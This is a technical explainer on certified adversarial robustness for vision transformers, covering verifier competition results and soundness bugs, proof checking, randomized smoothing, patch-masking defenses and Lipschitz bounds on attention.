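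Suppose two hypothetical models each classify 600 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack succeeds on 100 of those, leaving 500. For the first model, a quick bound certifies 100 of the 500 and a slow search certifies 60% of the other 400, or 240 images, so its certified accuracy is 34%. For the second, the quick bound certifies 400 and the search certifies 60% of the other 100, or 60 images, so its certified accuracy is 46%. On a benchmark that contains only the images left for the search, both models would score 60%.

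A different benchmark in the 2026 competition gives both kinds of figure for the same networks. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with methods designed to make certification easier, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. As Ladner and colleagues report, two of the networks differed only in width and had these results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255:

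| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network has lower certified accuracy, but it may not be less robust. The search ran out of time more than twice as often on the wider network, so the comparison partly reflects how well the verifier handles each network. If every undecided image were robust, the standard network would reach 72.6% and the wider one 74.6%.

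For the competition, Kaulen chose ten images per network, six of them because they had taken more than 100 seconds or had timed out. The best tool settled 38 of the 60 images across the six networks, or 63%. That figure depends on how he chose the images, so it cannot be used to work out the certified accuracy of any of the networks, which ranged from 28% to 66%.

Ladner and colleagues do not report results on a full test set for the two vision transformers. The transformers' certified accuracy cannot exceed their clean accuracy, which is 59.8% for the two-layer network and 62.2% for the three-layer one.

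## When a verifier's answer can be trusted

When a verifier refutes a property, it returns a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once on that image. When it proves a property, it usually returns only the verdict. People who doubt the proof can run other verifiers or attack the network to look for a counterexample. The proofs counted in the competition therefore depend on the verifiers' code being correct, and some verifiers have had bugs.

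### ACT's 200 proofs

In 2026 the tool ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Ladner and colleagues list ACT's score without explaining it.

ACT's running times are suspicious. It took between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, not counting startup, on each of the first 86 instances, including about 40 that no other tool settled. It took about as long on the easiest problems in ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. A verifier that searches normally needs longer for harder instances, and α,β-CROWN took more than 20 seconds on several. A single pass without search could take the same time on every image, but the benchmark's proposers had removed the images that plain bound propagation could easily verify. To verify the remaining images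 in a single pass, ACT would have needed a much tighter way of bounding attention, and the competition report's description of ACT doesn't mention one.

ACT was also weak on convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100 it proved 35 instances, while the best tool proved 127. But it did not claim a proof for any of the 33 instances where other tools found counterexamples, and it found counterexamples for 14 of them itself. So ACT does not report every instance as proved, and if its transformer result is wrong, the fault is probably in the code that handles transformers. ACT has a check for such faults, which runs sample inputs through the network and tests whether the intermediate values stay within the computed bounds. The check catches a wrong bound only if one of the samples produces a value outside it.

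The organizers penalized ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks, but not all of these were false proofs. A claimed violation without a valid counterexample gets the same penalty. Three of the ten penalties were on ACAS Xu, where ACT correctly refuted 46 of the 47 false properties, so at most one of the three was for a false proof. The other seven were on a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, where ACT refuted one of the eight false properties, so those penalties could be for false proofs or for invalid counterexamples.

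None of this shows that any of the 200 transformer answers is false. The proposers had run an attack with 1,000 random starts on each image and dropped the images where it succeeded, so many of the remaining properties may well be true. But a program that printed "proved" every time, without reading the network, would also have got a perfect score. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

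The same thing had already happened on this benchmark. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the verifier Marabou reported proving the whole benchmark in 2023, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

Testing a verifier for soundness requires false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, because most verifiers start with a quick attack, and if it succeeds, the code that produces proofs never runs.

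Zhou and colleagues trained networks to have such counterexamples. They generated random 5-by-5-pixel images with random labels. For half of the images, they picked a secret point near a corner of the perturbation set, where every pixel value changes by at least 98% of ε. They then trained the networks to give the wrong class at each secret point and to resist attacks everywhere else. The wrong class had to win by only 0.01, because a larger margin would have made the point easier to find. Because the two goals conflict and defending against a new attack tended to undo the defence against earlier ones, they kept the attacks from the last 300 rounds in training.

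Afterwards Zhou and colleagues attacked the networks much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks. They kept only the 206 counterexamples, across 26 networks, that these attacks failed to find. Two of the networks are small vision transformers with two attention heads, and the attacks missed all ten counterexamples in each. In the one they examined more closely, changing each pixel value by about 0.0007 was enough on average to restore the correct answer, compared with an ε of 0.2.

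The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of nine of the ten false properties on one transformer and all ten on the other. Its developers suspect that the link to Gurobi's quadratic solver is at fault, but nobody has found the exact cause. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave no wrong answers on the transformers, but they found none of the 20 counterexamples and so gave no answers. This is weaker evidence of soundness than correct answers would be.

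Both tools failed on convolutional networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across the image and averages the values inside it. They share a library, auto_LiRPA, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. When it moved by less, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. With their usual splitting of activations, both tools reported proofs of all ten false properties on two of these networks. The developers have since fixed the bug. Verifiers that share code can make the same mistake, so their agreement can mislead.

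The competition has included its own version of SoundnessBench since 2025. Every instance that year had a counterexample, according to Kaulen and colleagues, so a tool could avoid mistakes by never answering "proved." The 2026 version mixes true and false properties. Five tools each proved 14 instances, and α,β-CROWN refuted 45. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. α,β-CROWN received one, on the only instance that no tool settled, so it had probably submitted an invalid counterexample. ACT did not enter this benchmark. The benchmark's networks contain no attention, so they would not have tested ACT's transformer code.

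### Real numbers and rounded ones

Even a bug-free verifier usually proves a statement about real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in that order therefore gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Two machines that add the products in an attention score in different orders can get slightly different scores from the same image.

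Rounding can make the verifier's lower bound slightly too high and the deployed network's margin slightly lower than in exact arithmetic. Neither error is likely to matter if the bound is 0.3, but either could reverse the result if the bound is 0.000001. A careful verifier guards against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the deployed network too, it must subtract an allowance for that network's rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, but their 2026 entry also used a graphics processor.

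Rounding in softmax needs extra care. The exponential of 89 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so programs usually subtract the largest score from all the scores first. This scales the numerator and denominator equally, so it would leave the weights unchanged in exact arithmetic, but it does change the rounding. The exact softmax solver of Rezazadeh and Davoodi uses a similar shift. They also describe how to evaluate the solver in interval arithmetic, which accounts for rounding, but they did not use interval arithmetic for the certified rates given earlier.

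The competition has to decide how exact a counterexample must be. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by up to a small tolerance, which could change the problem being solved. Suppose a property holds for all pixel changes up to ε but fails just beyond. One tool could prove the property, another could return an image slightly outside the perturbation set as a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

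Under the 2026 rules, the image must lie exactly inside the set. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is accepted and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but the result cannot count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference run also rounds, so other software could still give a different result for an image very close to the boundary.

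### When the deployed model is quantized

The gap is larger if engineers quantize the network to fit it on a small device. Quantization replaces weights and intermediate values with few-bit integers multiplied by a fixed step, so with a step of 0.25, 0.3 becomes 0.25. It also cuts off values beyond the largest integer at that integer. Because of these changes, a certificate for the original network does not automatically cover the quantized one.

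It does carry over if someone can bound the change. Suppose the original network has a margin of at least m on the whole perturbation set, and quantization changes no score by more than δ there. In the worst case the correct class loses δ and another class gains δ, so

quantized margin ≥ m − 2δ.

With the toy network's smallest margin of 0.3, the bound would stay positive for a δ of 0.1, but for a δ of 0.2 it would be negative and prove nothing.

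*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds this change. The method sends one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized one, then subtracts the outputs. Rounding to an integer moves a number by at most 0.5, so a noise term of that size can enclose the rounding error. The method encloses rounding and the cut-off together with one noise term per neuron, whereas treating them separately would add two.

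On the ACAS Xu networks, this method was on average about 300 times faster than the symbolic version of QEBVerif, an earlier tool. A slower variant with extra constraints gave error bounds 70 to 85% narrower than QEBVerif's at the two smallest input radii, but QEBVerif's bounds were narrower at larger radii. Debbas and colleagues note that exact methods for quantized networks scale poorly.

The new method covers only ReLU networks. Attention could magnify small errors in the queries and keys, which is also a difficulty in proving global robustness.

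### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier could also write down its proof for a simpler program to check. The toy network shows what such a proof contains. The earlier search split the problem at h₂ = 0, and in the case h₂ ≥ 0 the margin is −x₁ + 4.5x₂. The perturbation set guarantees that

0.6 − x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ − 0.2 ≥ 0.

Adding the first inequality once and the second 4.5 times gives −x₁ + 4.5x₂ ≥ 0.3. In the other case, the margin is x₁ + 0.5x₂. Adding x₁ ≥ 0.4 and x₂ ≥ 0.2 with multipliers 1 and 0.5 gives a minimum of 0.5.

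The proof therefore consists of the split and four multipliers. The checker derives both formulas from the network, confirms that the two cases cover everything, and adds up the inequalities in exact fractions. It does not matter how the verifier found the multipliers, because wrong ones fail to give a positive bound. A search with a million cases needs multipliers for each, so proofs can become very long.

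Parts of attention would fit this scheme well. The planes that enclose a product follow from inequalities such as (q − a)(B − k) ≥ 0, which a checker can confirm by multiplying out. Softmax is not much harder, because the derivation of the exact solver supplies a test. A claimed bound ρ is correct if Σ (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ is not negative even with the worst mass for each token. In the earlier example, with coefficients −1, 1 and 2 and masses between 1 and 2, a claimed bound of 0.25 gives −2.5 + 0.75 + 1.75 = 0, so the claim is correct. A bound of 0.26 gives −0.04, so the checker rejects it. The masses are exponentials, which a computer can't store exactly, so the checker would also need guaranteed upper and lower limits for each.

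Research on such proofs is growing. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers, including *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs* by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who also develop NeuralSAT. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof-producing verifiers work only with the verifier they build on, so they can't be used to test most others. Neither group describes a proof format that covers a whole attention layer. The interval method of Rezazadeh and Davoodi produces a proof for the softmax step, but not for the products, layer normalisation or anything after the attention layer.

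A checker must also interpret the network and the property correctly. A checker that used the same pooling formula as auto_LiRPA would have accepted the false proofs. Properties can also be misread. The competition's original file format had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The 2026 version of the format has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

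### A verifier written with an AI agent

The Stony Brook team wrote Vibecheck in two months with an agent that ran mostly on Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, optimized linear bounds, an exact solver and a new branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. It settled 3,108 instances in the competition's main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties in either track. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, received 58 penalties.

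Penalty counts are only a rough guide to soundness. The tool Agate received 955 penalties, and its author reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. But Vibecheck received none, which means it never claimed a proof where another tool had a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN alone found 1,182 valid counterexamples in the main track. This is considerable evidence that Vibecheck is sound on ReLU networks, which made up most of the benchmarks.

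There is much less evidence for transformers. None of the transformer instances had a known counterexample, so the competition had no way to catch a false proof among Vibecheck's 111 proofs. On the first 86 instances, α,β-CROWN also proved nearly all the ones that Vibecheck proved. This agreement is reassuring if the two programs fail independently, but a coding agent may have picked up methods, and possibly mistakes, from the published code of older verifiers.

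The bugs in Marabou and auto_LiRPA predate Vibecheck, so AI agents did not create the problem of unsound verifiers. But agents can write a large verifier faster than people can review it, and more teams will probably use agents for this. A proof checker can be much smaller than a verifier, so people could review it line by line and let code that nobody has fully read search for the proofs. The checker would also be easier to qualify under safety standards that require evidence about the tools themselves. The competition does not yet require proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

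## Certificates from noise and masking

The verifiers described so far need code that correctly handles every operation in the network. Another family of methods uses only the network's answers. These methods run the network on many altered copies of an image, take a vote, and prove that no change in the perturbation set can overturn it. The proof works for any classifier, so attention and hundreds of millions of parameters pose no special difficulty. But the certificate covers the voting procedure, not the original network, and each answer requires running the network many times.

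### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats this with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that comes up most often. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of image x gets that class. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within Euclidean distance

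R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. That is enough to enclose the ε = 1/255 pixel ball around the 64 by 64 stop sign photograph, which needs a radius of 0.43.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this result in 2019. An attacker who moves the image by a distance r also moves the centre of the noise by r. The noise distributions around the original and moved images overlap, which limits how far the winning share can fall. In the worst case, the base classifier's boundary is a plane at right angles to the movement, and the share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 can reduce the share from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, at which point another class could win.

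The formula assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the more general version, which also uses the runner-up's probability q:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If the top class has 60% and no other class has more than 10%, this raises the radius from 0.13 to 0.38.

### What the samples guarantee

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it. It picks the likely winner from a small batch of noisy copies, counts that class's votes in a fresh and larger batch, and replaces p with a lower confidence limit. The table shows the resulting radius for σ = 0.5 and an error probability of 0.1%:

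| Noisy copies | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

The verifier therefore has at least a 99.9% chance of drawing noise that leads to either a true certificate or no certificate. An attacker who chooses the image cannot lower this chance without predicting the noise, because the probability is over the verifier's own random draws.

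Each certificate has a small probability of being false, so false certificates accumulate with use. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would need 108,000 certificates an hour, and with an error probability of one in a thousand, up to 108 of them could be false on average. However, with 100,000 copies and 90% agreement, lowering that probability to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from 0.63 to 0.62. Regulators may or may not accept a stated error probability as evidence, however small it is.

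The certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, note that a practical system may use as few as ten. Near the edge of the certified ball, the correct class may have barely more than half of the ideal vote, so a vote over ten copies could easily give the wrong answer. A system can guard against this by using more copies and abstaining when the vote is close.

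Computing the certificate takes far more runs, typically 10,000 to 100,000 per image, according to Delattre and Cao. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls such numbers impractical for large models that process both images and text, and studies how the radius and accuracy change with fewer samples. The loss often seems tolerable. In the table, cutting 100,000 copies to 1,000 shrinks the radius by only 12% when 90% of the copies agree, but by 36% when all of them agree.

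*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network around the image. The paper reports certification almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. The approximation can differ from the network on very noisy copies of the image, so the guarantee depends on accounting for that difference.

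### A denoiser in front of the transformer

Smoothing works only if the base classifier can recognize noisy images, and ordinary classifiers can't. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of half the brightness range. Early work trained classifiers on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and others introduced in 2020, instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The same proof applies because the denoiser and classifier together act as the base classifier.

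Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. They matched σ to a step in the model's noise schedule and ran the model once per noisy copy. The usual chain of small denoising steps would have taken hundreds of runs, and the classifier was less accurate on images denoised that way.

Their ImageNet classifier was BEiT-large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters, and they retrained neither model. On 1,000 test images, certified accuracy was 71.1% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0, 38.1% at 1.5 and 13.1% at 3.0. The best earlier method had certified 57% at 0.5. A model specially trained for smoothing certified 23.4% at 3.0.

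With a vision transformer of 87 million parameters, smoothing reached 76.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, or 79.3% after the transformer was fine-tuned on denoised images. That radius covers every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most ε = 1/255, the set used in the 2026 competition's transformer benchmark, whose networks were more than a thousand times smaller. Smoothing can therefore certify models that are too large for bound propagation, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network.

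The radii look less impressive on larger images. The Euclidean radius needed to enclose the ε = 1/255 ball is 0.22 for a CIFAR-10 image, 1.52 for a 224-pixel image and 9.8 for a full-HD camera frame. On a 224-pixel image, a radius of 0.5 allows every pixel to change at once by only a third of a brightness step. Larger images can also tolerate more noise, though only if the classifier or denoiser uses the extra pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the radius needed, but averaging each group of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double as well.

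Computing one certificate still takes a long time. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser and classifier processed 825 copies a second on an A100 graphics processor, so 100,000 copies took about two minutes. The ImageNet models took 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. At that rate, 10,000 copies take about four hours if the figure is per copy, or about eight minutes if it is per batch. Either is far too slow for a moving car, but engineers could still use the certificates to evaluate a model before deployment.

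Later work has tried to improve the denoising. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that a denoised image equals

x + σ(e − e′),

where e is the actual noise divided by σ and e′ is the denoiser's estimate of it. The remaining error grows with σ and gives the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. They searched for noise whose denoised image misleads the classifier and trained the classifier on those cases. They report the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

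*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested a multi-step denoiser in front of BEiT-large. Classifying by a vote over five denoised versions instead of using one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images.

### Noise after the patch embedding

An older method called PixelDP can add the noise inside the network instead of to the pixels. Its proof comes from differential privacy, a theory developed to keep published statistics from revealing one person's data. Let M be a randomized procedure, and let x and x′ be any two images at most L apart. M is differentially private at that distance, with parameters λ and δ, if for every set T of outcomes

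Pr[M(x) in T] ≤ e^λ Pr[M(x′) in T] + δ.

This limits how much the vote can change between the two images. The top class, with probability p, is safe from a runner-up with probability q if

p > e^(2λ) q + (1 + e^λ)δ.

This condition is stricter than necessary for pixel noise. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, and all other votes going to one rival, the top class needs 90.3% of the votes. At that share, the condition certifies a radius of 0.39σ for Gaussian noise of size σ, while the smoothing formula certifies 1.30σ. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, also ranks certificates from the smoothing formula ahead of those from differential privacy.

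Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, examined where this noise can be added in a vision transformer. The proof requires a limit on how much a change in the pixels can change the values that receive the noise. Standard attention has no such limit over unbounded inputs, so they added the noise just before it, after the linear map that turns patches into tokens. They rescaled this map after every training step so that it could not increase Euclidean distances. Because the attention layers come after the noise, they cannot weaken the guarantee.

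Adding the noise after the first attention block instead left accuracy the same at every noise level. This does not certify robustness, because nothing limits the size of the signal, and training can presumably enlarge it until the noise has little effect.

PixelDP can use Gaussian or Laplace noise, but the Laplace version failed on the transformer. At the lowest noise level, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 28.9%, compared with 84.8% for Gaussian noise. The cause was a rule inherited from convolutional networks that summed the weights over a whole patch, which shrank the tokens to about 4% of the noise. Limiting how much Euclidean distances could stretch instead raised accuracy to 85.5%. The old Laplace proof did not cover this change, and a simple conversion would have required about 111 times as much noise, so Yan and colleagues adapted a newer bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions.

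The study certified the repaired models using 300 noise draws per image at 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, one small transformer classified 81.1% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 51.65% at a radius of 0.05. Plain pixel smoothing, with the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, certified 75.75% at that radius. If every pixel changes equally, a radius of 0.05 allows each to change by less than a quarter of one brightness step. Pixel smoothing therefore remains the better certificate, and the study's main contribution is to explain how noise interacts with a transformer's first layer.

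The study also shows how certified accuracy can be misleading. On house-number photographs (SVHN), some models gave the same answer for every image. No perturbation can change that answer, so such a model has a certified accuracy of 19.6% at every radius, which is the share of images in the class it predicts.

### Votes over masked images

Gaussian smoothing does not help against a sticker because the sticker can move the stop sign photograph by a Euclidean distance of almost 21. Masking works better because a sticker affects only a limited part of the image. If the network receives only a part without the sticker, its output is the same as before the attack.

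*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to transformers. The method hides all of an image except a vertical strip 19 pixels wide and uses the network to classify what remains. It repeats this for all 224 strip positions and takes the most common class. A sticker 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. In the worst case, 50 votes move from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. A result of 170 to 54 is safe because the attack leaves at least 120 to 104, but 160 to 64 is not. The method uses no random noise, so the certificate has no error probability.

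A vision transformer suits this method because attention works on any number of tokens, and each token carries its own position. The model can therefore drop the tokens that the mask covers completely. A 19-pixel strip touches only 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens, and the computation needed for attention scales with the square of the number of tokens. A convolutional network needs a full grid, so it has to process the blank pixels too, and it takes several layers to combine information from distant parts of the strip.

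On ImageNet, with a 32 by 32 pixel sticker covering 2% of the image, the transformer certified 38.3% of images and classified 69.3% of clean images correctly. A large convolutional network certified 28.1% and classified 61.4% of clean images correctly. The transformer took 31.5 seconds for 1,024 images, compared with 694.5 seconds for the convolutional network. Using only every tenth strip reduced the transformer's time to 3.2 seconds and its certified accuracy to 36.9%.

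### Two rounds of masks

Showing the network only a narrow strip hides most of the picture, which lowers accuracy. PatchCleanser, also from 2022, hides only a small part at a time. It uses a set of masks large enough and close enough together that at least one fully covers the sticker, wherever it is. Certification requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask by itself.

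This suffices because the mask that covers a sticker added later restores the correct answer, and adding any second mask leaves that answer correct. Another mask may leave the sticker visible and produce a wrong answer, but adding the covering mask corrects it. Only the correct answer can therefore stay the same under every second mask. PatchCleanser first checks whether the one-mask answers disagree, then uses a second round of masking to test any mask whose answer differs from the majority.

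The test is hard to pass when a single mask can hide what matters, such as the digits at the centre of a speed limit sign. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, used 36 masks on German road signs, which requires 666 predictions per image. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had a certified accuracy of 4.8%. Training on images with pairs of masks, especially over the centre, raised it to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean images with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They trained each network once, tested 2,000 images and did not try a transformer.

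Transformers handle missing parts of an image better than convolutional networks do. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet, for a sticker covering 2% of the image, as 62.1% with a vision transformer and 53.0% with a ResNet.

Running a whole model for every pair of masks is slow. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, reduce the cost by restricting attention in the early layers to groups of neighbouring tokens. In their fastest version, each group is a strip 32 pixels wide, so a 2% sticker affects at most two of the seven strips. The expensive layers then run once, and the masks apply to their output. Xiang and colleagues compared the methods on one workstation graphics processor:

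| Method on ImageNet, 2% sticker | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Smoothed transformer of Salman and colleagues | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchCURE, fastest | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, highest certified accuracy | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The fastest version runs almost as quickly as the undefended model, which addresses the usual objection about latency, but it loses 17 percentage points of certified accuracy. All these double-masking certificates also assume a maximum sticker size and do not hold for larger stickers.

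Lyu and colleagues report a higher figure, 75.5%, with only one round of masks. Their masks cover every possible sticker position exactly k times. If the answers disagree, the method returns a class that appears exactly k times, or the majority class if there is none. They prove this coverage, but not that an attacker cannot overturn the vote. With 40 masks and k = 6, for example, a sticker could leave seven answers correct and change the other 33 to the same wrong class. No class would then appear exactly six times, so the method would return the wrong majority class. The 75.5% should therefore not count as certified accuracy without a further proof.

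### Images that already have a sticker

The certificates in the table start from a clean photograph with a known label. An image from a deployed camera has no known label and may already contain a sticker. If the system uses its answer for the unmasked image in place of the label, a successfully attacked image always fails the double-masking test, because masking the sticker changes the answer.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with up to four masks. When the test with two masks fails, the method looks for a first mask after which no combination of three more masks changes the answer. If it finds one, it certifies that it would return the same class for the clean image. The proof assumes that the camera's image contains at most one sticker of the stated size.

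MRCert was tested on 500 ImageNet images attacked with 16-pixel stickers. When the attack fooled the underlying transformer, MRCert returned the correct class with a certificate for 35.1% of the images, compared with none for PatchCURE. With 32-pixel stickers, it did so for 24.8%. MRCert's extra masks reduce the ordinary certified accuracy on clean images, from 63.5% to 57.8% for the smaller sticker. Certification takes about 2.4 seconds per image on one graphics processor, so a car could not use it for every frame.

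### Guarantees about averages

Conformal prediction also uses samples and an error probability, but it returns a set of possible classes instead of one and guarantees how often that set includes the correct class. Engineers run the model on labelled images not used in training, record an error score for the correct class of each image, and choose a cut-off from those scores. With 999 images and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score, and the returned set contains every class whose error score is no higher than that. For new images from the same source, the set includes the correct class at least 90% of the time.

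Conformal prediction's 90% guarantee is an average over images, so the method can fail on nearly every foggy image if fog is rare. The guarantee also holds only if new images resemble the labelled ones, which an attacker can prevent. Smoothing certificates don't need this assumption, because their only randomness is the noise the verifier adds. Researchers can combine the two methods, but conformal prediction alone does not establish local robustness.

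Testing random points from the perturbation set gives a different guarantee, a statistical bound on the share of the set that produces wrong answers. If the model answers correctly on 10,000 random points, we can be 99.9% confident that it answers wrongly on at most 0.07% of the set. An attacker needs only one wrong point and does not search at random. The counterexamples that researchers hid in SoundnessBench took up a share of their perturbation sets far smaller than 0.07%, so 10,000 random points would almost certainly have missed them.

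## Changing the architecture and training so that certification works

Smoothing does not change a network's weights, but each certificate takes thousands of runs. If a network is built so that its scores cannot change quickly as the input changes, a single run gives both an answer and a radius within which the answer holds. Most parts of a standard transformer make such a network difficult to build. Researchers have replaced these parts one after another, and the networks with the best results no longer use attention.

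### A radius from a single run

Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the network's list of class scores, so that moving the image by a Euclidean distance r moves the list by at most L·r. The margin over a rival class depends on two of those scores. It falls fastest when the correct score drops and the rival's rises by the same amount. The squares of the two changes add up to at most (Lr)², so each change is then at most Lr/√2, and the margin falls by at most √2·L·r. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

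R = M(x) / (√2·L).

For a margin M of 0.4, the radius is 0.28 when L = 1 and 0.0028 when L = 100. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both M and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged, so a small L helps only if the margins stay large.

Engineers compute L once, after training. Each certificate then takes one run of the model and one division, and has no probability of error. The calculation doesn't require the correct label, so a camera system could compute a radius for every frame. Without a label, though, the radius guarantees only that nearby images get the same answer, not that the answer is right.

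Finding the smallest valid Lipschitz constant L is NP-hard even for simple networks, so researchers usually bound each layer and multiply the bounds. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, and a ReLU's is 1. The product can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they change nothing and the true constant is 1. Orthogonal matrices, which only rotate and reflect, avoid this problem because they preserve every distance.

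Residual connections make the product of the blocks' Lipschitz constants grow quickly. A block that adds φ(z) to its input z has a constant of at most 1 plus the constant of φ. A 12-layer vision transformer has 24 such blocks, so even if every φ has a constant of 1, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. *LipsFormer* (2023), a transformer design with bounded constants, multiplies each φ by a small factor. With a factor of 1/24, the bound becomes (1 + 1/24)²⁴, or about 2.7.

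### Attention on unbounded inputs

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. They consider a token whose vector is zero. Its query is also zero, so all its scores are equal and it attends equally to every token. If the token moves slightly away from zero, its attention weights change, and they change faster when the other tokens are further apart.

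Three tokens with one number each are enough to show this. Let the tokens be 0, m and −m, and let each token serve as its own query, key and value. The output for the first token is the average, 0. If that token rises slightly, its output rises at a rate of

1/3 + 2m²/3,

where the second term is the variance of the three tokens. The rate is 1 for m = 1, 67 for m = 10 and 6,667 for m = 100.

This growth comes from multiplying queries by keys and attention weights by values, not from softmax. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, correcting earlier papers that gave 1.

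Pixel values have limits, so attention inside a vision transformer does have a finite constant on real images. It may still be too large to use. Luo and colleagues quote a bound for one attention head whose inputs lie within a distance δ of zero:

√3 · ‖W‖ · √(‖A‖²δ⁴(4n + 1) + n).

Here n is the number of tokens, W is the matrix that produces the values, A combines the query and key matrices and includes the division by √d, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. With 197 tokens and both norms equal to 1, the bound is 54 for δ = 1 and about 4,900 for δ = 10.

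Kim and colleagues proposed scoring tokens by distance instead. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d),

and one matrix produces both the queries and the keys. Expanding the square gives ‖qᵢ‖² − 2qᵢ·kⱼ + ‖kⱼ‖². The first term is the same for every j, so softmax cancels it. Apart from a factor of two, the only difference from ordinary attention is therefore a penalty on long keys. In the three-token example, the tokens at m and −m now lose nearly all their weight as they move away, and the rate never exceeds 1.7. Queries and keys have to share a matrix because otherwise a distant token could still have a key close to the query.

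The new bound holds for every input, but it grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. For one head of width 64, with 197 tokens and weight matrices of norm 1, it is about 24. The residual connection raises this to 25 per layer, so the bound for twelve layers is 25¹², or about 6 × 10¹⁶, not counting the feed-forward blocks.

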